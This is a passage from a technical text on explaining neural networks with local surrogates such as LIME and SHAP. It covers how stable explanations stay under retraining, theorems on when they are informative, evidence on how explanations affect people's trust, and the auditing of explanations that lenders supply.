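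SPEX needs tens of thousands of queries for one explanation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many for a similar gain in faithfulness. It fits boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to the model's outputs on partly deleted prompts, then extracts the largest interactions. The reader sees only those interactions because the trees would be unreadable.

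The saving depends on a pattern that Butler and colleagues observed in language models, in which a strong interaction usually comes with strong effects from smaller groups of the same features. Where this doesn't hold, the trees may miss the interaction. Suppose a model answers correctly only when it has exactly one of two conflicting passages. If each passage is kept or deleted at random with equal probability, deleting either one makes no difference on average. Splitting on either passage then doesn't improve the fit of a tree that chooses its splits one feature at a time.

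## Testing whether the explanation survives retraining

A surrogate describes only the network it was fitted to, even if the fit is perfect. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that a low salary was the main reason for a rejection and sets out to earn more. By the time the applicant reapplies, the lender has retrained its network on newer data, and the new network relies mainly on the credit score. The explanation was correct for the old network but no longer applies.

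### Why equally accurate networks rely on different features

In the table with two matching thermometers, any model $ax_1 + bx_2$ with $a + b = 1$ fits the real records perfectly. Suppose the analyst trains the model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. Because the two readings are equal, every adjustment changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so $a - b$ keeps its random starting value.

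A model that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.1 therefore ends with 0.7 and 0.3, while one that starts with −0.2 and 0.4 ends with 0.2 and 0.8. The two models give the same output for every real record, but a perfect surrogate shows the first thermometer as the main reason for the first model's output and the second thermometer as the main reason for the second model's.

A network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples exactly has to meet $n$ conditions, which typically leaves $p - n$ directions in which the weights can move without losing the exact fit. Some changes to the weights, such as renumbering the neurons in a hidden layer, leave the network's output the same everywhere. The rest affect the output away from the training examples, where most altered inputs lie.

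The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a small tolerance of the best model's error. Researchers can't list every model in this set for a large network, so they usually sample it by retraining with new random seeds.

In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained each of several models 100 times, from logistic regressions with six parameters to networks with about 34,000. On simulated data with 500 training examples, the models' average accuracy ranged only from 72.4% to 73.8%, but individual predictions varied far more for the networks than for logistic regression. Changing only the training seed moved the networks' predictions about as much as drawing a new training sample did. They found the same in data on deaths after heart attacks.

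One measure, the decision flip rate, is the share of pairs of networks that place a patient on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. With 100 networks, it can't exceed about 0.5. At that rate the networks split about evenly, so using one network picked at random is like deciding the patient's treatment by coin toss.

*Empirical Evidence of the Hidden Costs of Overparameterization*, from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, also reports that overparametrised models give unstable individual predictions when the data stay fixed. This instability can persist as the training set grows, whereas predictions from simple logistic regressions become more stable. This is good evidence that overparametrised models are less stable in practice, but comparing neural networks with logistic regression changes the type of model as well as the number of parameters.

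When retraining changes the prediction, a new explanation is to be expected. The thermometer models are a harder case because their predictions agree. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show why no ranking can solve this. If one model relies more on income than on debt, and an equally accurate one relies more on debt, a ranking that stays the same after retraining must be wrong about one of them unless it declares a tie. The preprint covers global rankings, mainly for boosted trees, but this step of the argument also applies to local ones.

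The same problem arises when the replacement is a different type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that people may have to change different things under a tree-based model than under a linear one, even if both models classify them identically.

### Training seeds and explainer seeds

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared how stable explanations are when the model is retrained and when only the explainer seed changes. The model seed controls training, and the explainer seed controls which background records SHAP uses to fill in removed columns. They varied one seed at a time over five runs, which gives ten pairs of explanations for each record.

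They explained decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, ordinary neural networks and FT-Transformers (transformer networks for tables) on four datasets. German Credit has 988 loan applicants, Diabetes has 392 patients, and ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit each have about 45,000 people. Most results come from Kernel SHAP with 100 background records per explanation.

On the two small datasets, changing the model seed generally altered the explanations more than changing the explainer seed. On the two large ones, the reverse was true. The explainer's share of the variation depends on how much computation the analyst uses, so this result doesn't mean that explanations from large datasets survive retraining. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, 49% of pairs of runs on the same network had different top three features with 100 background records, and 19% did with 1,600. On Diabetes,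 using all the training records as background reduced the figure to about zero, but extra background records can't remove the differences between networks.

Hwang and colleagues didn't vary the training seed and the explainer seed together, so they can't show whether the explainer is noisier on some networks than on others. On German Credit, Kernel SHAP had to sample 1,024 of the 65,536 column combinations, and the explainer seed didn't control which ones it drew.

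To judge whether a disagreement was large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with disagreement between random explanations. For magnitudes, they divided a total of 0.4 among the features at random, giving the top third 60% to 80% of it on average, and calculated the typical Euclidean distance between two such explanations. For rankings, they shuffled a common ranking twice and compared the results. Each extra pair of features in reversed order multiplied a shuffle's probability by between 0.3 and 0.5. They counted a disagreement between real explanations as large if it exceeded the lowest baseline value.

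The share of pairs above the baseline rounded to 0% on every dataset when measured by Euclidean distance. When measured by membership of the top three, the share for the FT-Transformer was 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

Near-ties can produce this pattern. If four features have values of 0.060, 0.050, 0.041 and 0.040, and the last two swap values in the next run, the top three change even though the explanations are only 0.0014 apart. But the top feature also differed, in 42.9% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, compared with 4.4% on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes.

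The baselines exaggerate the contrast. With the total fixed at 0.4, the distance threshold for Give Me Some Credit is about 0.125. The explanations were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from ones that used the full background, so they were unlikely to exceed it. The ranking baseline is stricter. On German Credit its threshold is a Jaccard distance of 0.298, and replacing one feature out of three gives a distance of 0.5, so any change in the set of features exceeds the threshold. The raw share of runs in which a feature changes is easier to interpret than either baseline.

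The paper opens with a case that is far from typical, an applicant to whom the network gave a 94% probability of bad credit. Two runs on the same network gave this applicant top-three lists with no features in common. The median applicant had three features that reached the top three in at least four of the five runs, while this applicant had none.

### Initial weights, batch order and dropout

The model seed in that study covers every random choice in training. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three of these choices: the initial weights, the order of the training batches, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They trained 100 networks for each choice, varying only that one, and another 100 varying all three.

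The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on three tabular datasets and ResNet-20 classifiers on two image datasets. The network for ISOLET, which has 617 measurements of each spoken letter, has about 230,000 parameters for about 5,600 training examples. The standard deviation of test accuracy, in percentage points, was as follows (ranges cover four batch sizes).

| What varied | ISOLET | Digits | Waveform | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
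|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 1.6–1.8 | 0.4–0.6 | 1.1–1.3 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.2 |
| Batch order | 0.9–1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9–1.2 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.2 |
| Dropout | 0.8–1.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.2 |
| All three | 1.5–1.8 | 0.5–0.6 | 1.1–1.2 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.2–0.3 |

On the tabular data, varying the initial weights had the largest effect of any single source of variation, and varying all the sources together had little more. On the image data, the sources all had about the same effect.

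The near-optimal networks had similar accuracy but often made different predictions. At least two of them predicted different classes for up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the share was usually under 20%. These figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, because an image counts even if only one network differs from the rest. If each of 100 networks had an independent 0.7% chance of differing on an image, about half the images would count.

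Apicella and colleagues then took pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input and compared their most important features. On tabular data, the overlap was generally lowest when the initial weights varied, and higher when only batch order or dropout did. The thermometer model is an extreme case, because its explanation depends only on the starting weights, not on the order of the records. On images the differences were again smaller, but the image networks also had a different architecture, so the cause is unclear.

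The four explainers in this comparison were Vanilla Gradients, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. None is a local surrogate in the sense used here, because none fits a small model to the network's outputs on a sample of altered inputs. Han and colleagues could rewrite the first three as linear fits, but over neighbourhoods unlike LIME's. The results are therefore relevant to local surrogates only as evidence about the networks. That evidence is quite clean, because these explainers don't rely on random draws, which could cause disagreement by themselves.

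Differences in gradients between retrained networks don't show how much LIME's explanations would change. Two networks could have small ripples in their outputs in different places, which would give them very different gradients at one point but nearly the same surrogate over a wide neighbourhood.

### Telling a noisy explainer from a changed network

If the explanations disagree after retraining, the explainer may have failed, in which case more samples or better settings should help. The explanations may also differ because the two networks work differently. An analyst who always assumes the same cause will either miss real differences or report false ones between networks that behave alike.

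Comparing two sources of variance separates these cases.

1. Retrain the network about ten times on the same data, with new initial weights each time as well as a new batch order and new dropout. Changing only the batch order would probably understate the variation. Keep the networks whose accuracy is within a tolerance chosen in advance.

2. Compare their predictions for the explained input. If these differ, report that first, and compare explanations only among the networks that agree.

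3. Explain each network with $R$ different seeds, say five. Keep the features, fill and neighbourhood width the same throughout.

4. For each feature, calculate the variance of its coefficient across seeds within each network, and average this over the networks. Call the result $s_w^2$. Then average the coefficient over the seeds for each network, and calculate the variance of these averages across networks, $s_b^2$.

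5. Estimate the variance due to retraining as

$$s_{\text{retrain}}^2 = s_b^2 - \frac{s_w^2}{R}$$

The subtraction is necessary because an average over five seeds still contains some sampling error. If the result is negative, treat it as zero.

Suppose each network is explained with five seeds, the standard deviation across seeds is 0.04, and the standard deviation of the network averages is 0.03. The retraining variance is 0.0009 − 0.0016/5 = 0.00058, about a third of the seed variance of 0.0016. Most of the disagreement between single explanations therefore comes from the random draws, and using more altered inputs will reduce it. If the two standard deviations were 0.01 and 0.08 instead, almost all of the disagreement would come from the networks, and more altered inputs would barely reduce it.

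The two sentiment networks from the beginning gave the word "good" coefficients of +0.10 and −0.05. With 100 random draws, the standard errors of these coefficients are 0.03 and 0.015, and the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.034. The gap is 0.15, more than four times its standard error, so the networks do differ. With only ten draws, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.11, too large to tell whether the networks differ.

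Retrained networks may differ on altered inputs but still agree on real records. The two thermometer models, for example, agree on every real record but would show a large retraining variance. The analyst should therefore also compare the networks' outputs on real records near the explained one.

Two small variances don't prove that the explanation is right either. The zero coefficients that LIME gives a linear model with five bins would recur for every seed and every network. Ten retrainings may also miss part of the Rashomon set, because retraining finds the networks that a particular training procedure tends to reach, and others may fit the data just as well. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in deciding who gets scarce healthcare, where a sample of equally good models left out many equally good allocations.

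### Averaging over networks

If the networks differ, one remedy is to average their explanations. When the surrogates are fitted by least squares to the same altered inputs with the same weights, their average is exactly the surrogate of the averaged network, whose output is the mean of the individual outputs. This fails if each surrogate selects its own features. For the two sentiment networks, the averaged coefficient of "good" is +0.025, which is what LIME would give for a network that scored "good" at 0.75.

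Averaging the explanations therefore works well for an organisation that also averages its networks' predictions. If it deploys only one of the networks, the averaged explanation describes the combined model instead of the deployed one, so the reasons a patient gets may not apply to their prediction.

Caraker and colleagues give a formula for the number of models needed to settle which of two features matters more:

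$$M = \frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two features' importance, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. The 2.71 is $1.645^2$, which corresponds to a 5% chance that the averages come out in the wrong order. If $\sigma$ is twice $\Delta$, the analyst needs 11 models. If the features are equally important on average, no number of models is enough, and the analyst should report a tie. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* mentions an earlier, similar proposal to report a partial order instead of a complete ranking.

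### Smoother training

Another remedy is to train so that every run reaches a similar solution. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, does this for the thermometers. It also shrinks the gap between $a$ and $b$, so both end up near 0.5 whatever their starting values.

Meyer and colleagues proved a more general version for networks retrained on slightly changed data. Under simplifying assumptions, the distance between the old and new parameters is at most

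$$\sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{\gamma}} + C$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of the original model, $d$ is the distance between the two datasets, $\gamma$ is the strength of the weight decay and $C$ is a small constant. A smaller change in the parameters limits the change in the gradients, and smoother activation functions tighten that limit.

The experiments used networks with five layers of 50 neurons. On life-expectancy data from the World Health Organization (WHO), the networks were trained on the years before 2012 and then retrained on all years. Retraining changed the gradient by an average of 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with weight decay of 0.001 and 0.003 with weight decay of 0.01. Part of this drop may only reflect smaller gradients, since weight decay shrinks the network's weights. But on loan data, stronger weight decay also improved agreement on the top features and the direction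 of their effects, which doesn't depend on the gradient's scale. Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, cut the gradient change on the WHO data from 0.150 to 0.076.

They also recommend fine-tuning the old network instead of retraining from scratch, but the evidence that this makes explanations more stable is weak. Fine-tuning more than halved the change in the parameters, from 3.50 to 1.53, while the change in the gradients fell only from 0.150 to 0.122.

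With ReLU and mild weight decay, the share of predictions that kept the same top three features with the same signs was as follows.

| Data | Columns | LIME | Kernel SHAP | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO life expectancy | 18 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| HELOC loans | 23 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Adult income | 6 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.96 |

LIME and Kernel SHAP score poorly on the two wider tables, though their scores may reflect seed variation as well as differences between the networks. SmoothGrad scores much better. C-LIME converges to SmoothGrad, so with enough samples it should be about as stable, but with less local detail.

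Meyer and colleagues started each retrained network from the same initial weights as the original and changed only the data. Their results therefore don't measure variation between training seeds, and explanations may well be less stable under ordinary retraining with new initial weights.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes using the same library of concepts in every training run, so that the units of explanation stay fixed. This makes explanations from different runs easier to compare, but the runs still produce different parameters, so a concept's contribution can change between runs.

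### Reporting the spread

Smoother training may reduce accuracy, and it can't help with a network that is already in use. The analyst can still report how much the explanation varies. Apicella and colleagues recommend giving the standard deviation of each feature's importance across networks, or the share of networks in which the feature ranks first.

The report should give the deployed network's results separately from those of its alternatives. For "not good", the entry might read "good: +0.10 in the network that made this prediction, −0.05 in an equally accurate one". The reader can then see that "good" raised the deployed network's score, on average over the altered texts, and that it might lower a retrained network's score.

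Explaining several networks usually takes little computation compared with training them. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics card to produce 9,000 explanations, or roughly ten seconds each. But almost no one can train a large language model ten times. When retraining is not feasible, an explanation's stability under retraining is unknown, so the explanation should name the exact version of the network it describes and should not be used after that version is retired.

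## Deciding what the explanation reveals about the network

Even if a surrogate fits the network closely and its coefficients barely change with new seeds or retraining, the analyst still has to decide what a reader may conclude from it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give the example of an "explanation" that just repeats the network's prediction, which is perfectly faithful but teaches the reader nothing. Their stricter test is whether the explanation narrows down the functions the network could be computing.

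### A definition of "informative"

The definition starts from what the reader already knows, expressed as a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the network's function $f$. The class might be "decision trees of depth three" or "all differentiable functions". The prediction for the input $x_0$ rules out some members, and the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$ may rule out more:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

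$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

An explanation is trivial if it rules out none of the functions the network might be computing. For example, an explanation that always names the patient's largest measurement rules out nothing, because it would be the same for every network. Ruling out only a few odd functions tells us little more, so Günther and colleagues also require the remaining set of functions to be less complex than the original set.

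They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Draw $n$ inputs at random from the data and toss a coin for each to give it a label of +1 or −1. Then pick the function in the set that matches these labels best. The Rademacher complexity is its average score over many repetitions:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

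Here $\sigma_i$ is the random label of input $x_i$. For functions with outputs between −1 and 1, $R_n$ is 1 if the set can fit any labels. It is 0 if the set contains only one function, because a random label is as likely to agree with that function as to disagree. An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$.

For example, suppose the reader knows that the function is $wx$ with $w$ between −1 and 1, that inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that $x_0 = 0$. The prediction at $x_0$ is 0 for every $w$, so knowing it doesn't rule out any of these lines. With $n = 1$, the best line for a random input $x$ scores $|x|$, and the complexity is the average of this score, 0.5. The gradient at $x_0$ is $w$, so knowing it leaves only one line and reduces the complexity to 0.

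### Gradients of smooth and jagged functions

Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are informative for linear functions with any number of features. They then allowed small, steep wiggles, so that the reader knows only that the function is differentiable and is within $\varepsilon$ of some linear function. This makes gradients uninformative, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

The proof starts with the function that fits the coin tosses best. None of the $n$ random inputs coincides with $x_0$, so a small ball around $x_0$ contains none of them. The proof changes the function only inside this ball, so that its gradient at $x_0$ matches the one given in the explanation. Its outputs at the $n$ inputs stay the same, so it fits the noise as well as before. Knowing the gradient therefore does not reduce the complexity at all.

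The same proof works for all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Explaining more inputs doesn't help, since one can bend the function near each of them.

Limiting how steep the function can be isn't enough to make gradients informative, because a small bend need not be steep. The gradient must also change slowly. If it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then moving a distance $\lambda$ in a direction $u$ gives

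$$f(x_0 + \lambda u) \ge f(x_0) + \lambda\,\nabla f(x_0)\cdot u - \frac{\beta\lambda^2}{2}$$

so an increase is certain for any distance below $2\,\nabla f(x_0)\cdot u/\beta$. Suppose a loan applicant's score rises by 0.01 per £1,000 of income, and this rate changes by at most 0.001 with each further £1,000. Any raise below £20,000 is then certain to increase the score. If the rate could change by 0.1 instead, the certainty would end at £200.

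The alternative is to certify the explanation over a region. The developer reports the gradient and guarantees that it changes by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance within a radius $r$ of the input. Günther and colleagues proved that this is informative even if the reader knows only that the function is differentiable and has a maximum steepness. Queries alone can't provide the guarantee, because the function can wiggle between any two queried points.

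ReLU networks need particular care because their gradient jumps at the boundary of each linear region, so no finite $\beta$ holds across a boundary. Nearly all of LIME's altered inputs lie beyond the nearest boundary.

### From gradients to surrogates

These theorems are about the raw gradient at one point. Günther and colleagues expect many of them to also hold for gradients averaged over small neighbourhoods, but LIME's neighbourhood is usually wide. Whether a wide neighbourhood helps depends on the class of functions.

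If a network computes a linear function plus tiny wiggles, a surrogate fitted over a wide region can reveal the underlying slope even where the gradient does not. Suppose the surrogate is fitted to inputs perturbed with normal noise of standard deviation $s$, as in C-LIME. Wiggles of height $\varepsilon$ can then change a coefficient by at most about $0.8\,\varepsilon/s$, because a normal variable lies on average 0.8 standard deviations from its mean. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $s = 1$, the limit is 0.04, so the surrogate gives the underlying slope to within 0.04. For the same wiggles and $s = 0.001$, the limit is 40, which is too loose to be useful.

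For the class of all differentiable functions, width makes no difference. A coefficient is a weighted average of outputs over the neighbourhood. To match the coin tosses, we can add a spike at each of the $n$ random inputs, narrow enough to barely affect the average, and cancel the remaining effect with a slight change elsewhere. An $R^2$ of exactly 1 over the whole neighbourhood would rule out such spikes, but no finite number of queries can establish it.

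What an explanation reveals about the network depends on what the reader already knows about it. If they know only the architecture, overparametrisation is a serious problem. The breast-cancer network in the section on richer surrogates had about 190,000 parameters and 30 input columns. An explanation with 30 coefficients imposes 30 conditions on those parameters, and fitting random labels for another 569 patients imposes 569 more. The parameter count suggests, but does not prove, that many different parameter settings could satisfy all of these conditions. For a linear model of the same table, the 30 coefficients and the prediction would determine the whole model.

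But training favours some of the functions an architecture can represent over others. The class of all differentiable functions includes ones with a spike at every patient, whereas in the measurements on image networks, the largest networks were smoother near their data than medium-sized ones. An explanation might well reveal something about the networks that training tends to produce, but nobody knows how to calculate the complexity of that class.

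The definition also gives only a yes-or-no answer. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that as $\beta$ grows from zero, the gradient goes from determining the function completely to being uninformative, and that they can't say which values of $\beta$ still allow useful explanations. Some accurate image classifiers have low curvature, so a useful value is possible.

### SHAP and Anchors on decision trees

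Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though, unlike the gradient, it depends on the model's outputs far from the explained input. The SHAP values for a record depend only on the tree's average output and on its outputs for records that share at least one exact column value with that record. If the columns are continuous, randomly drawn records share none. A deep enough tree can therefore fit the coin tosses without changing the SHAP values, by putting a tiny leaf around each of the $n$ records and restoring the average with a small change somewhere else.

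The result holds even for additive models whose components are deep trees, although SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to such a model correctly.

SHAP becomes informative when the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, and some sets of records use up all of them. Fitting those records then largely determines the tree's average output. The SHAP values also determine this average, since they add up to the prediction minus the average. For some labels the two averages conflict, so no tree can both fit the labels and have the given SHAP values. This argument applies only when $n$ is large enough for random records to use up the leaves.

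Correlated columns can make SHAP uninformative again. In one of the paper's examples, two columns always agree, like the two thermometers in the section on altered inputs. Changing the model's outputs for pairs of values that never occur can then change the SHAP values without affecting any prediction on real data.

For Anchors, whether a rule is informative depends on its precision, the share of inputs meeting its conditions that get the same answer. A rule with a precision of exactly 1 is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it rules out any other answer in a whole region. A rule with a lower precision is informative for trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth, since the exceptions may lie exactly where the $n$ random records fall. Sampling cannot establish a precision of 1. Even if 1,000 sampled inputs all get the same answer, up to about 0.3% of the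 rest could be exceptions at 95% confidence.

I don't think these results show that an imperfect anchor is useless. The proof allows the tree to be chosen after the records are drawn, but in practice the network is fixed before the next patient arrives. If 95% of real patients who meet the conditions get the same answer, a new patient who meets them has a 95% chance of getting it too. SHAP values and the prediction together also give the model's exact average output, even for a tree of unlimited depth. "Uninformative" here means that the explanation doesn't limit how well the class can fit random labels on $n$ inputs. This is weaker than the paper's claim that such explanations provide no tangible information.

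### Predicting what happens if a feature changes

Readers often have a narrower question, such as whether a higher income would raise their score or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied how well a reader can answer such questions from the explanation alone.

The reader has to choose between two possible behaviours within a set distance of the input, for example "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models in the class. A reader who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin, fair or biased, gets values that add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for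 certain explainers, no way of reading the explanation does better:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The theorem covers explainers that are complete and linear. Complete means that the feature scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over a set of background records. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, so the theorem applies to Kernel SHAP once it has enough samples. The theorem doesn't cover LIME because LIME isn't complete.

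Two conditions must hold. Some background records must have values of the feature outside the range in question, which is almost always true. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do.

A model with one column is enough to show how the proof works. Let the background values be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the explained value be 0. Compare these two models:

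$$f_1(x) = x - \max(0, |x| - 0.2) \qquad\qquad f_2(x) = -x - \max(0, |x| - 0.2)$$

Within 0.2 of zero, $f_1$ rises and $f_2$ falls. Both output 0 at the explained value and −0.32 on average, so both get a SHAP value of +0.32. This is a correct comparison with the background, but it doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower $x$. This can happen even with simple models, since each of these has only three straight pieces.

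Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at the average case, using models of the form $ax^n - x$ with $n$ at least 2 and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at $x = 1$, the SHAP value and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these models. This holds if the background values average zero, a condition they leave out. With $n = 2$ and a single background value of 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models.

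They also proved that the plain gradient is always enough to determine whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. As worded, the proposition uses the same distance for every model in the class, which can't work if some models are flat at the input and steep just beyond it. Like Günther and colleagues' theorem, the proposition also requires a limit on curvature.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds on each of eight tabular and image datasets. They explained 20 examples per network, then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the network actually responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying the features to which the network was sensitive. LIME, SmoothGrad and plain gradients could do better on simple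 tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, so this doesn't show how LIME would do with whole segments.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one group of correlated features is enough to make a linear attribution fail, even on an extremely simple function. It recommends scoring groups of features instead of individual features, much as treating "not good" as one phrase removed the misleading weight on "good".

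Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question first and then querying the network directly. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, the analyst can raise the income in the record in 20 steps and look at the score after each one. The answer is reliable for the incomes tested, as long as the altered records are realistic.

### Trust and judgement

Readers see only a list of features and may draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't support. Knab and colleagues note that many studies of LIME variants ask participants to rate explanations. Participants can give a high rating to an explanation they like even if it misleads them.

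In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model had written from SHAP values for normal and abnormal heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether the reports would help a cardiologist notice a wrong prediction.

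Larger reviews have found that explanations are associated with better decisions as well as more trust. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Of 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. In one study, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with explanations based on similar examples. In another, it rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that included SmoothGrad explanations, but the AI's predictions may account for much of that gain.

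People's accuracy can also improve without their judgement improving. Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Without explanations, people follow it in 70% of the cases where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong, so they answer correctly 66% of the time. If explanations make them 15 percentage points more likely to follow it in both cases, they answer correctly 75% of the time. But they also accept 65% of its mistakes instead of 50%, so they are no better at spotting them.

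| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI when it is right | 70% | 85% |
| Follow the AI when it is wrong | 50% | 65% |
| Answer correctly overall | 66% | 75% |

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern in tutoring decisions. Novices were more inclined to trust the AI's suggestions, which made them more accurate overall but also more likely to follow wrong suggestions. In most conditions, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, whose accuracy was 0.8.

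*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people agree with AI recommendations more often, whether or not the AI was right. Explanations written by language models had the same effect on reliance. A possible reason is that people take the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and don't evaluate its content, as they did in a study cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). If this is common, even an explanation that is trivial in Günther and colleagues' sense could increase trust.

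A systematic review cited in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* found that explanations could raise clinicians' trust when clear and clinically relevant, but could have no effect or lower it when confusing. But clarity is a poor guide to whether an explanation is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites evidence that explanations showing where the AI might fail helped people decide when to rely on it, and that making people engage with the explanation before deciding reduced over-reliance.

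The evidence that explanations raise trust is stronger than the evidence that they help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, and little of it concerns local surrogates. A better test would report how often people follow right predictions and how often they follow wrong ones, and would separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates these effects by revealing the prediction and the explanation in stages. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay participants judged 15 skin-lesion cases each and earned a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the predictions, so they had no incentive to overstate or understate their trust.

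### Sentences the explanation supports

A careful statement about an explanation includes what was compared and over which inputs. The table contains such statements for results from earlier sections and for the examples above.

| Result | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| "good: +0.10", from all four versions of "not good" with equal weights | "Versions of this text with 'good' score 0.1 higher on average than versions without it." | "The word 'good' raised this text's score." |
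| "Posting" has a positive weight for atheism | "Around this message, the classifier counts 'Posting' towards atheism." | "People who write 'Posting' tend to be atheists." |
| Income has a C-LIME coefficient of +0.01 per £1,000, with a noise level of £5,000 | "Averaged over records similar to yours, with incomes mostly within £10,000 of yours, the score rises by 0.01 per £1,000." | "Earning £5,000 more will raise your score." |
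| A column has a SHAP value of +0.32 in a one-column model | "The output for this value is 0.32 higher than the average for the background records." | "Increasing this value would raise the output further." |
| A column has a coefficient of zero with five bins | "Being in this range rather than the others makes no difference on average." | "The network ignores this column." |
| An anchor has a precision of 0.95 | "About 95% of altered inputs that meet these conditions get the same answer." | "Everyone who meets these conditions gets the same answer." |

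A few more queries can settle some of the unsupported claims. Deleting "good" from "not good", for example, shows that the word lowered this text's score. Adding £5,000 to the applicant's income and querying the network again shows whether the extra income would help. But no number of queries to the network can show whether people who write "Posting" tend to be atheists.

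## Checking explanations supplied by someone else

Extra queries can settle many doubts about an explanation, but a rejected loan applicant usually can't send any. The lender runs both the network and the explainer, and gives the applicant one decision and one list of reasons. Providers can arrange for explanations to look harmless, and the applicant can check only that the reasons are consistent with the decision, which would also be true of invented reasons.

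Applicants can pool the decisions and explanations they have received, or a regulator can collect them from the lender. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many of them such an auditor needs to tell whether the explanations match the network.

### Regions, local loss and local mass

The framework treats a local explanation at an input $x$ as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$. $R_x$ is the region where the explanation is supposed to hold, and $g_x$ is a simple classifier that should agree with the network $f$ inside it. An anchor already has this form, since its conditions define the region and $g_x$ gives the same answer throughout. For gradient methods, the region is a ball around the input and $g_x$ is linear. LIME's weights fade with distance without a cutoff, so the provider would have to state where the region ends. Shapley values have neither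 a region nor a local classifier, so the framework doesn't cover SHAP.

Two quantities describe each explanation:

$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \,\big|\, x' \in R_x\bigr] \qquad\qquad \Lambda(x) = \Pr\bigl[x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

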